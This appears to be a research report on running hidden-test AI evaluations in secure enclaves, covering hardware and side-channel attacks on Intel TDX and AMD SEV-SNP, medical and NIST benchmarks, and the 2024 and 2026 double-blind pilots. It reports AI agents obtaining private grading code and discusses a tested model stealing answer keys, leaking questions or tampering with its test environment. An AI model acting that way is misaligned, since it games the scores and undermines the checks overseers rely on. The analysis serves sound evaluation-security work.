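Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside what their products promise to stop. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it said so, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It does offer an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025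 for a different physical attack.

The manufacturers can't easily repair the encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update couldn't fix it, and *TEE Anchor* also says that a fix requires new hardware. In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported another hardware attack, DDRop, which defeats the memory protection of both TDX and SEV-SNP by silently discarding some of the data the processor writes.

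Buyers may expect more than the manufacturers promise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system built on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's protected mode as protecting against several kinds of attacker, including "someone with physical access", an attacker Intel does not promise to protect against. The same paper describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but Verma and Drean say it is unencrypted.

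### Attacks that need only software

Intel and AMD do promise to keep out an operator who attacks with software, and they have had to fix failures in that protection. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a software-only attack that can read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. The attack starts from the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted because cloud companies control it, as Tom's Hardware explains. AMD published an advisory in April 2026, with patches for three generations of processors.

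A firmware patch reassures an evaluator only if the machine can prove that the patch is installed. AMD ties each chip's signing key to the firmware version to stop a machine with old firmware from passing as an updated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Starting from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys and could then forge a report for any firmware version. An evaluator who gets a report from a Milan chip can't tell whether the firmware is up to date and probably shouldn't accept the report.

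Fixes can also arrive slowly. For two further AMD flaws, Skyfall and Mior, The Hacker News reports fixes dated August 12, 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware packages only in November and December. Google and Intel reviewed Intel's TDX together, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports one flaw that allowed a full compromise and four that leaked memory.

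The software attack most relevant to private tests recovers the prompts. Before a language model processes a question, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table. The operator of the machine can't read the enclave's memory but can observe which parts of it are being used. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) inferred the text from these observations. They recovered 287 of 500 questions word for word with one small model and 316 with another. At those rates, an operator would get about 570 to 630 of the 1,000 chemistry questions exactly, and much of the text of most others. However, the 500 questions were single sentences, and longer passages contained more errors. Hornetz and colleagues warn that protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU.

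This attack requires knowing the model's vocabulary, the list of text pieces in the table. An outsider couldn't use it against a closed model with a secret vocabulary, but the model's developer knows the list. The attacker also spent about six hours beforehand sending its own prompts to the same running program. An enclave that accepts only the evaluator's questions wouldn't allow that.

This leak can be fixed in software. Hornetz and colleagues rewrote the tokenizer so that its memory use no longer depends on the text, with what they consider an acceptable slowdown, and *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends this kind of fix and leaves it to whoever writes the software inside the enclave. AMD's *TDXRay* classes such leaks as known and outside its threat model. Other parts of a language model may leak too, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes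 that nobody has systematically studied leaks from attention patterns or from the stored record of a conversation.

### When the developer holds the machine

A cloud company usually owns the servers and runs the software that manages customers' virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, explains that customers have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, even though the design assumes the company's software is hostile.

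This assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents a server, because the cloud company has little use for the bank's records and would lose customers if it were caught stealing them. In an AI evaluation, the company that holds the machine may be the developer, as when Trask and colleagues tested a Google model on Google's cloud. A developer could benefit a lot from reading the test, and it already has physical access to the machines in its own data centre. The experiments show that the hardware wouldn't reliably stop a developer that tried to read the test, though none of them shows that a developer has ever done so.

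Giving the machine to the evaluator puts the weights at risk instead. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

The two sides could use a neutral data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places, and Intel says platform owners can identify their machines during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines until better hardware arrives. The neutral host wouldn't see either secret in normal operation, but both sides would have to trust it to guard the servers, so they would again rely partly on a third party, which the enclave was supposed to replace.

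### What the model's outputs reveal

An enclave has to release some result, and a model's outputs can reveal private details of the model even if the hardware works perfectly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). The attack did not reveal the rest of the weights, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to it. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their audit system doesn't prevent customers from extracting details of a model through prompts.

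Evaluators have since started asking for more than an API normally provides, including next-word probabilities and activations. On a 1,000-question test, a total score between 0 and 1,000 carries just under 10 bits of information. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per question and the evaluator gets the probability of every possible token at each step, the output is 257 GB, assuming a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two bytes per probability. That is more than the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each. Most of the output is redundant, and it wouldn't amount to a copy of the model. But developers can't easily tell what somebody might work out from it, so they restrict these signals. As a compromise, an enclave could calculate the score from the probabilities and release only the score.

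### The tested model as a thief

The tested model has to read the questions, so an enclave can't hide them from it. According to OpenAI, AI agents obtained private grading code from its research computers in July 2026.

A model that finds the answer key can get a perfect score without knowing any chemistry. With an internet connection, it could also copy the questions to a place where a later training run might pick them up. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*).

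An evaluator can keep the answer key in a separate enclave that receives the model's answers and sends nothing back. The evaluator can also erase the model's working memory after every question, and can disconnect the network unless the test needs it.

### What a failed attack would show

One successful attack refutes a security guarantee for the hardware it worked on. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, since the attackers may have lacked the time, the equipment or the right idea. In 2020, researchers estimated that a memory-tapping setup cost about $170,000, so enclave vendors and users could argue that such attacks were too expensive to worry about. Five years later, Chuang and colleagues tapped memory with a setup that cost less than $1,000.

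It is also unclear how well NVIDIA's GPUs would withstand a direct attack. TEE.fail got around their protection without breaking into the chip. A lack of published attacks would be weak evidence of security, because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found the system very hard to inspect.

Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a score harder to fake but creates more places where the secrets could leak. If two platforms each have an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could fake both scores is 1%, but the chance that at least one platform leaks the questions and the weights rises from 10% to 19%. In practice, Intel's and AMD's weaknesses aren't independent, since both use the same kind of memory encryption and TEE.fail worked on both. If every attack that broke one also broke the other, the second machine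 would add no protection against a fake score.

Using the second machine is a serious risk for a private test, because an evaluator can repeat a run with a doubtful score but can't undo a leak. The evaluator could reduce this risk by running all 1,000 questions on one platform and a random 100 of them on the other, then comparing the answers to those 100. The second machine could then leak at most a tenth of the test, though it would still hold all of the developer's weights.

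## Medicine and face recognition: sending the model to the data

Hospitals were testing AI on records they couldn't release years before anyone proposed running language models in enclaves. Privacy law and the terms of patients' consent often prevent scans and records from leaving the hospital, so the developer sends the model there.

The developer packs the trained model and the software it needs into a container, a file that should run the same way on different computers. The data holder tries the container on harmless sample data, then runs it on the real records. A scoring program compares the model's predictions with the correct diagnoses, and only the scores leave the site. Researchers call this the "model-to-data" approach. It protects the records, but the data holder gets a working copy of the model.

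### The mammography challenge

*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes a large competition of this kind, the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge. Teams wrote software to predict whether doctors would diagnose breast cancer within a year of a mammogram. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system, provided 144,231 exams from 85,580 women on condition that participants could neither download nor view them. The teams submitted their software in containers, which the organisers ran behind a firewall.

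The organisers used half of the US data for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for the final ranking. Each team could get at most nine leaderboard scores. Luck could still raise a team's best score by about 1.5 standard errors, so it mattered that the final ranking used data from different women. In all, 126 teams from 44 countries took part, and 31 submitted a final entry.

The organisers then ran the 20 best entries on a second hidden set, from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, which they had not used for training. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the software gives a woman with cancer a higher score than a woman without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

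| | US final set | Swedish set |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 43,257 | 166,578 |
| Women with cancer | 283 | 780 |
| Best entry's AUC | 0.858 | 0.903 |
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.9% | 83.9% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared by radiologists | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared by the best entry, if it caught as many cancers | 66.3% | 81.2% |

In the US, the best entry would have called back 337 of every 1,000 healthy women for more tests, while the radiologists called back 95. Schaffter and colleagues suspect the Swedish set was easier because women there went longer between screenings.

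The entries ranked in almost the same order in the two countries, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical order). A correlation this high is easier to reach when the entries differ widely in quality, as these did (the median AUC in the US was only 0.611). It is still good evidence that the ranking didn't depend on the peculiarities of one health system. Small differences between entries are less reliable, because the tens of thousands of US exams included only 283 cancers, which gives each US score a standard error of about 0.014.

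### MedPerf: 41 models at 32 institutions

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons that sends each model to many hospitals. A committee defines the medical task and supplies containers that prepare the data and calculate the scores. Each hospital prepares and labels its own cases, downloads the models and runs them. It then reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. The central server stores no patient data or models. The models don't need a network connection while they run, so the hospital can more easily check what data leaves its systems.

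The largest published trial was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which 41 models marked the parts of brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report results on 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents. They measured how well a model's marking Ŷ overlapped with the reference marking Y:

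DSC = 2|Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|).

If an expert marks 100 points in the scan, the model marks 80, and 72 of the points are marked by both, the DSC is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.8. The top-ranked model had a median DSC above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at some and failed badly on individual patients at others.

Setting up the software took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls. Running it was easier, since one GPU could process 100 patients with all 41 models in 86 hours. Five institutions could run only some of the models, partly because older containers didn't work with their GPUs. The organisers had to leave four institutions out of the ranking.

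MedPerf has kept growing. By August 2024, 51 institutions had registered data for a follow-up study, according to MLCommons.

### Encrypting the model as well

A model sent to 32 sites could be stolen from any of them. If each site had an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would be about 28%. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledged this risk but left most of the protection to the model's owner. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop* (2026) reports that medical competitions, including one on surgical AI, struggle to attract companies because nobody guarantees to protect their models.

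In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons launched a version of MedPerf that runs in enclaves. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that it uses Google's Confidential Space on machines with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The hospital and the developer each encrypt their files with their own keys before uploading them, and neither the other side nor Google should be able to read them.

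This version gives up part of the original idea, because the patient data leaves the hospital, though encrypted. A hospital whose rules forbid any transfer might be unable to use it. The hospital also has to trust the hardware, and researchers had already extracted the key behind TDX attestation by tapping a machine's memory. Google has less reason to attack a test of another company's tumour model than a test of its own Gemini, so the arrangement is probably safer for most medical software than for a frontier model.

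The FeTS researchers are already using the technology. Mitchell cites a model that was 95% accurate at one hospital and 63% at another, so an average would misstate its accuracy at both.

### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has run commercial face recognition software on hidden photographs for many years. A developer compiles its algorithm into a library that fits NIST's standard interface. Compiled code is hard for people to read, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its source code. For a test on video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) also requires developers to run a validation package first, so that NIST can check whether the software gives the same output on NIST's machines as on the developer's.

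In one test of software submitted in 2018, NIST used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. According to Machine Design, the participants had no access to the photographs. A later report, NIST (2020), uses a main set of 26.6 million portraits and lists each developer's accuracy by name. For a 2017 test, NIST (2017) said it would also measure speed, storage and memory use, which matter to an agency searching millions of faces.

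NIST's rules largely prevent the selective reporting that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. Under the participation agreement, NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name, so a company can't test 27 versions and reveal only the best. NIST also limits developers to one submission every four months in its main face recognition tests. Despite these rules, Biometric Update counted 814 face verification algorithms from 296 developers between 2017 and 2022. Its article *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that new companies were still joining in March 2026.

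NIST keeps the software, so it can run new tests on old entries. In 2019, it tested 189 algorithms on 18.3 million images to see whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. In March 2026, its programme for fingerprints left on surfaces, ELFT (2026), ran every active algorithm on more than 2,000 prints that had never been public and updated all the results. An evaluator with only API access can't do this once the developer has withdrawn a model.

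The method also works for material that NIST could hardly send to companies. In 2016, NIST planned to run face recognition algorithms on images of child sexual exploitation, to help developers make the algorithms more accurate on such images.

NIST and the DREAM organisers show that models can be compared and ranked publicly on hidden data when one trusted body runs every entry, because all entries are then tested on the same cases, on the same kind of machine and under the same limits. In the FeTS challenge, 32 institutions shared the work of running the entries, and differences in their hardware left some results missing.

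### Errors that nobody can inspect

When a model fails on a hidden case, its developer can't look at the case to find out why. Zenk and colleagues could inspect failures only on the scans they held centrally. On some of these, the best model mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour. For most of the other institutions, they had neither the images nor enough patient information to explain a low score.

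The reference labels may also be wrong. After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of their cases with the organisers, who found major errors in 125 of them (10.4%). Some markings were empty, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the annotators had marked blood as growing tumour. Leaving out the faulty cases hardly changed the results, but the training data contained some of the same mistakes, so a model could have scored well by repeating them.

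Many institutions had also labelled their scans by correcting drafts from earlier AI models. The best entries' typical score of over 0.9 is higher than the 0.83 that Zenk and colleagues give for agreement between human experts. Part of the reason may be that the entries were scored against labels first drafted by similar models.

Hospitals also record the same things in different ways. MedPerf's preparation software converts each hospital's data to a particular benchmark's format, but *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) finds that it lacks a complete way to match the meaning of data between sites.

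Zenk and colleagues found a way to check labels with less work. They ran a strong model on the shared cases and sorted the cases by how well the model agreed with the labels. The fifth with the lowest agreement contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could do this itself without sharing any scans. But correcting labels only where the model disagrees with them tends to raise that model's score, so the hospital should check some of the other cases too.

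Synthetic practice data helps catch a different kind of error, such as a program that crashes or misreads a column. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* describes a COVID-19 competition in which teams debugged their software on invented patient records. The organisers ran each entry on these records in a public cloud before moving it to a hospital server with the real ones. Tests on invented records can't show how accurate a model will be on real patients. *Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts* reports that in a similar competition on US veterans' records, one synthetic dataset had about as many women as men, while the real patients were about 95% male.

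### What the scores reveal about patients

A score can expose a patient if it covers too few people. Suppose a hospital reports that a model diagnosed 85% of 40 patients correctly, and a week later, with one more patient, reports 82.9% of 41. The model was right about 34 patients both times, so it was wrong about the new one. If the only possible answers are yes and no, anyone who knows the new patient's identity and the model's prediction for them can work out the diagnosis.

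A minimum group size prevents hospitals from publishing a score for very small groups, such as the only two patients over 90. It doesn't prevent the subtraction in this example, because both groups have at least 40 people. To prevent that, the hospital would also have to add new patients in batches. In practice, researchers don't apply such limits strictly anyway. Zenk and colleagues left institutions with fewer than 40 cases out of one chart, without giving privacy as the reason, and another chart has a dot for every patient. A dot that shows only the overlap between two tumour markings probably reveals little, but one that shows whether a diagnosis was correct could reveal much more.

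MedPerf returns only combined results. One participant at the Future of Privacy Forum's workshop asked what that protects, and the workshop summary describes the claim that such results are truly anonymous as contestable. The discussion also covered a precedent from genetic studies, where people extracted information from statistics that the US National Institutes of Health controlled. The workshop did not settle who should decide which results may be released.

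Outsiders can't repeat the test, so they also need detailed scores to check a result. The FeTS organisers published the full scores but kept the test scans private, partly because of the hospitals' restrictions and partly to reuse some of them. The DREAM Challenge required teams to release their algorithms, so a hospital can partly check the results by running the algorithms on its own mammograms. A company that sells its model is unlikely to agree to release it.

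### Models that the owner won't send

A hospital can test an open language model in the same way as a tumour model if it has powerful enough computers. The tumour models had to run on a single GPU, whereas Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 needed eight much larger ones. A hospital without that hardware can rent it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that MedPerf's enclave version can now spread a model over a cluster.

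For closed models, the main obstacle is getting the owner to agree to send the model. A company that sells face recognition software gives NIST a compiled library and may get a good public ranking in return. The owner of a frontier model would have to hand over the weights, and compiling the software wouldn't stop the recipient from running the model.

Tests of closed language models therefore tend to send the data to the model. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese medical benchmark, sends randomly chosen questions to the developer's server and keeps the correct answers on its own. The developer still sees the questions, as in any API test. Karargyris and colleagues suggest that MedPerf could test models such as GPT-4 with a container that forwards each case to the company's API. This approach would rely on services that promise to comply with health privacy law, but the patient records would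 leave the hospital in a form the provider's computers can read.

NIST's rules are easier to apply elsewhere than its method, because an evaluator can limit the number of submissions, require the publication of every result and keep a second hidden test without holding the weights. But if the records can't leave the hospital and the weights can't leave the developer, an ordinary container won't work, and the two sides need either an enclave they both trust or a much slower cryptographic protocol.

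## Pilots of evaluations that hide the model and the test from each other

AI developers and outside evaluators have run two pilots in enclaves. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed the procedure with a public model and public questions, so a leak would have revealed nothing secret. In 2026, Google DeepMind put a closed model into an enclave, and two evaluators tested it with prompts that Google wasn't supposed to see. Both pilots used PySyft, an open-source library from the nonprofit OpenMined, and Andrew Trask is the first author of both reports.

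### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The partners wanted to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used both their secrets, and how much work agreeing would take.

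Each organisation ran a server, called a Datasite, that held the organisation's "secret" file and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The enclave was on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. To connect the three machines, the partners had to change firewall rules and approve each connection.

A researcher from either organisation could then write the test in Python and try it on the mocks. The researcher submitted the code with policies that set out which files it could use, who would get the output and when it could run. Staff on both sides read the code, checked the enclave's attestation and signed their approval. The Datasites sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave only after both sides had signed. The result went to the researcher who had started the job, and the enclave shut down.

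Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or 4%. Even if the enclave had doubled the running time, working without it would have saved at most 36 seconds.

Half an hour is probably close to the best case, because everyone was available at once, the code only had to run a small model, and the whole architecture was visible. The 2024 report also lists the time each organisation needed to get internal approval for the pilot as a measure, but gives no figure.

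### Why secret code needs more than an enclave

An enclave protects a customer from a cloud company. In the 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues divide this protection into privacy, meaning the cloud company can't read the customer's data, and veracity, meaning it can't run a different program and pass off the result as genuine. A double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test items, requires privacy and veracity between two customers who share an enclave.

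This is easy if only the data are secret. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other their bank balances. To solve it, one of them can start an enclave with a short public program that reads two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and stops. Both read the program, use the attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

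In an AI evaluation, some of the code may be secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. If the inference code contained a line that sent every chemistry question to the developer's server, the questions would leak even though the attestation was genuine.

Trask and colleagues get around this by using the fact that secret programs are largely made of public parts. One layer of a neural network might compute

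y = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the layer's input and W and b are weights. The code calls three functions from a public library such as PyTorch: one multiplies arrays, one adds them and one replaces negative numbers with zero. A competitor gains nothing from knowing that a model adds numbers. The valuable information is in the order of the calls and the sizes of the arrays, so the developer blacks out those lines. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden code calls only functions on the agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or save it where another program would.

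This guarantee depends on the list and the checker. Large libraries contain functions that open files and network connections as well as ones that do arithmetic. Python also lets a program assemble a function's name while it runs, so the checker has to block that too.

Hidden code could also leak secrets through the results. If the evaluator's grading code could read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, it could report 1,000 of them as the "scores" for the 1,000 chemistry questions. Copying the whole model this way would take seven million runs, but one run would be enough if the developer had approved a large enough output. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's allow-list to exclude functions that could leak the developer's secrets as well as functions that use the network. According to *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by an OpenMined designer,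 OpenMined's earlier platform PyGrid relied mainly on differential privacy, which limits such leaks by adding random noise to results. Noise works well for statistics about many people, but an evaluator judging a model's written answers needs to read them unaltered.

### The double-blind procedure

For the chemistry test, the procedure in the 2026 paper would go like this:

1. The evaluator collects its questions and grading code, and the developer collects its weights and inference code. They agree to work together.
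2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft inside. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock. The mock model returns made-up answers in the right format, and the mock test contains invented questions. Each side downloads the other's mock and debugs its own code with it. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
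5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with the secret lines blacked out.
6. Each side reads the visible part of the other's code, gets confirmation that the hidden part uses only allowed functions, and approves or rejects the job.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed when they submitted it. Then it shuts down.

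Mocks won't expose every bug. If the real run crashes, the error message might include one of the secret questions, so the two sides also need to agree on who sees error messages.

The developer can veto any test at step 6, so the procedure doesn't help an evaluator the developer wants to keep out. It also doesn't require anyone to publish results, so a developer that receives every result could announce only the best one.

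### The 2026 pilot with Gemini

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the second pilot for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI is a think tank that promotes outside audits of leading AI companies.

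AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that tests how safely a model responds to hazardous requests. For each language, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The pilot used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. The companies that supplied the prompts had signed strict non-disclosure terms, and even the working groups that define AILuminate's hazards had only limited access to the prompts. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, which try to draw out content that is harmful in a Singaporean context.

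The enclave was a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent the weights into it, and Google's server software ran the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff then judged. OpenMined says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) |
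| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unreleased prompts from AILuminate and from Singapore's institute |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation services | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |
| Code that both sides could read | All of it | Some of it |
| Published measurements | Time for approval and running | None |

Like any API customer, AVERI saw only the model's responses to the prompts it sent, but the pilot hid those prompts better than an API does. Because people graded the responses, AVERI also avoided having to run an AI judge inside the enclave, a problem the earlier prototypes had not solved.

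As with GLM-5.1, the choice of machine was a clue to the model's size. The GPU's 80 GB of memory can hold 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so Flash-Lite probably has fewer than that, unless Google stored the weights in a more compact format or kept some in the computer's main memory.

Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for "our methodology and findings". There, Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked but give no scores, running times or number of prompts, so readers can't tell how safely Gemini responded. The paper puts the enclave's overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 article by NVIDIA, as the 2024 report also appears to do. Neither pilot compared an enclave with an unprotected machine. Overhead depends heavily on the software, so NVIDIA's figure is a poor guide to how Google's server performed.

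Scores would also have helped outsiders check that Google had loaded the same model it sells. AVERI could send 1,000 of AILuminate's public practice prompts to the enclave and the same 1,000 to Google's public API. If about 90% of the responses were safe, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of three points or more would suggest that the models or their settings differed. A dishonest developer could defeat this check by writing software that recognises the public prompts.

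Like the developers of the tumour models, Google can't see the hidden cases its model failed on. AVERI could describe the problem in general terms, or give Google a few of the prompts and drop them from later tests.

In their paper, Trask and colleagues say they believe they were the first to use enclaves to protect one organisation's frontier-class model and another's closed benchmark from each other. That is plausible, though "frontier-class" is generous for a year-old Flash-Lite model. OpenMined's broader claim, that one side had to put its secrets at risk in every earlier AI evaluation, goes too far, because an evaluator can download an open model and test it without either side risking a secret.

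### Code that AVERI couldn't inspect

The allow-list only works if the hidden code is made of public functions, but Google runs Gemini with functions of its own. Trask and colleagues decided that rebuilding the software from open-source parts was too big a job for the pilot, so some of Google's code went into the enclave without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against an allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

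This is a serious gap, because the allow-list was supposed to solve the problem of secret code. AVERI had to trust Google's assurance that the unread code didn't copy the prompts. Google might also have been wrong about its own software, since server programs commonly keep logs and an engineer could easily forget one.

Honest companies do make such mistakes. WhatsApp's Private Inference processes users' messages in enclaves so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can't read them. Meta had good reason to want the system to work, but the security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several vulnerabilities that undermined this privacy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes these vulnerabilities, which Meta has since patched, and warns that any input the attestation doesn't measure, and any missing check, can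 become a vulnerability.

AVERI may not have needed to read all of Google's code, because the enclave could have limited how that code communicated. In the pilot, Google's server used Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. If the enclave's operating system gave the server no other way to communicate, a hidden logging function could not have sent the prompts out of the enclave, and AVERI would have needed to inspect only the much smaller piece of software that enforced the restriction. But a program that uses a local socket can normally open network connections too, and Trask and colleagues don't report whether they blocked such connections.

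AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system, because outsiders can't reproduce its builds. Google publishes the expected hashes, the source code is open, and an outside party has validated the build process. But an evaluator still has to trust that the version Google listed matches the public source.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of advanced models' hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. That seems doubtful for the system they describe, which measures each layer of software as it loads. A later change would go unnoticed unless another program kept measuring, and the model might tamper with that program too.

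### Google as developer, cloud company and verifier

Trask and colleagues trust enclaves because they assume the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire. But in the pilot, Google owned the model, wrote the software that served it and ran the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm what Google's machine was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google.

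Google could therefore have cheated without Intel's help. Its unread code could have sent out the prompts, or its verification service could have approved a machine running different software. Google's staff could also have tapped the machine's memory, as the TEE.fail researchers did. There is no evidence that Google did any of these things.

Suppose AVERI thought there was a 2% chance that Google would try to steal the prompts, and an independent 2% chance that Intel would help. If the theft required both companies, the risk would be 0.04%. If Google could do it alone, the risk would be 2%, the same as if AVERI had used the ordinary API and relied on Google's promise not to look.

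If the unread code is harmless, the enclave still gave AVERI some protection that a promise doesn't, because it kept the prompts out of Google's ordinary logs. To read them, a curious employee would have had to defeat the hardware or change the software, which is much harder than opening a log file. The pilot therefore protected AVERI fairly well against accidents and snooping, but only weakly against a decision by Google to cheat.

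An imperfect set-up may be enough for a safety benchmark run with a cooperative company. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the think tank's audit pilots as an attempt to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", so AVERI had a reason to accept one. But Isaac and colleagues consider double-blind tests particularly important for cybersecurity and for government bodies. An agency with secret information about cyberattacks would have much more to lose if the developer looked at the test.

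The participants also had ties to one another. Trask works at both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined lists Google among its early supporters and thanks AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, for helping to guide PySyft over the years. These ties don't weaken the encryption, but they probably made it easier to agree on what could remain unchecked. Two organisations that distrusted each other might have refused to go ahead with the code unread.

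Using another company's cloud would remove some of Google's control. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the institute. The 2024 report also points out that anyone can run an attestation service, so an evaluator could run its own or choose one it trusts. But moving to another cloud would mean placing Google's weights on a competitor's machines, and Google might have to adapt server software written for its own. The move also wouldn't help AVERI with the unread code, which would still be inside the enclave.

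### Where the time goes

Trask and colleagues conclude from the pilots that legal agreements, code review and coordinating people are now bigger bottlenecks than computing. OpenMined lists practical problems with this coordination. Organisations don't want new holes in their firewalls, they update their software at different times, they may have conflicting rules about whom to trust, and their programmers have to write code for files they aren't allowed to see.

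The timing from 2024 supports this view, but only for a tiny test, in which people's work took 27 of the 28 minutes. Neither report measured how long the legal work takes. The biggest unfinished job in 2026 was rebuilding Gemini's software from parts that an outsider could check, which is engineering work that lawyers and reviewers can't speed up. Computing could also become a bottleneck again if evaluators move on to agent tasks that run for hours.

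A proper review of a developer's code would take far longer than half an hour. The consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google cloud service that handles AI requests from phones. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it between April and September, including 15 person-days on a public report. They examined the overall architecture and the source code of one server, among other things, but not the AMD-based platform underneath. An evaluator who wanted similar scrutiny of Gemini's software would need a budget for it, and Google would have to give the reviewers access.

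Evaluators could share the work of reviewing the code. If 20 of them relied on the same 100-day review, it would come to five days each. One firm could read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the hash of the version it approved, which every evaluator could then compare with the attestation. The firm would see the developer's code, but not the model's weights or the test questions. However, developers change their software often, and every change produces a new hash that somebody has to approve.

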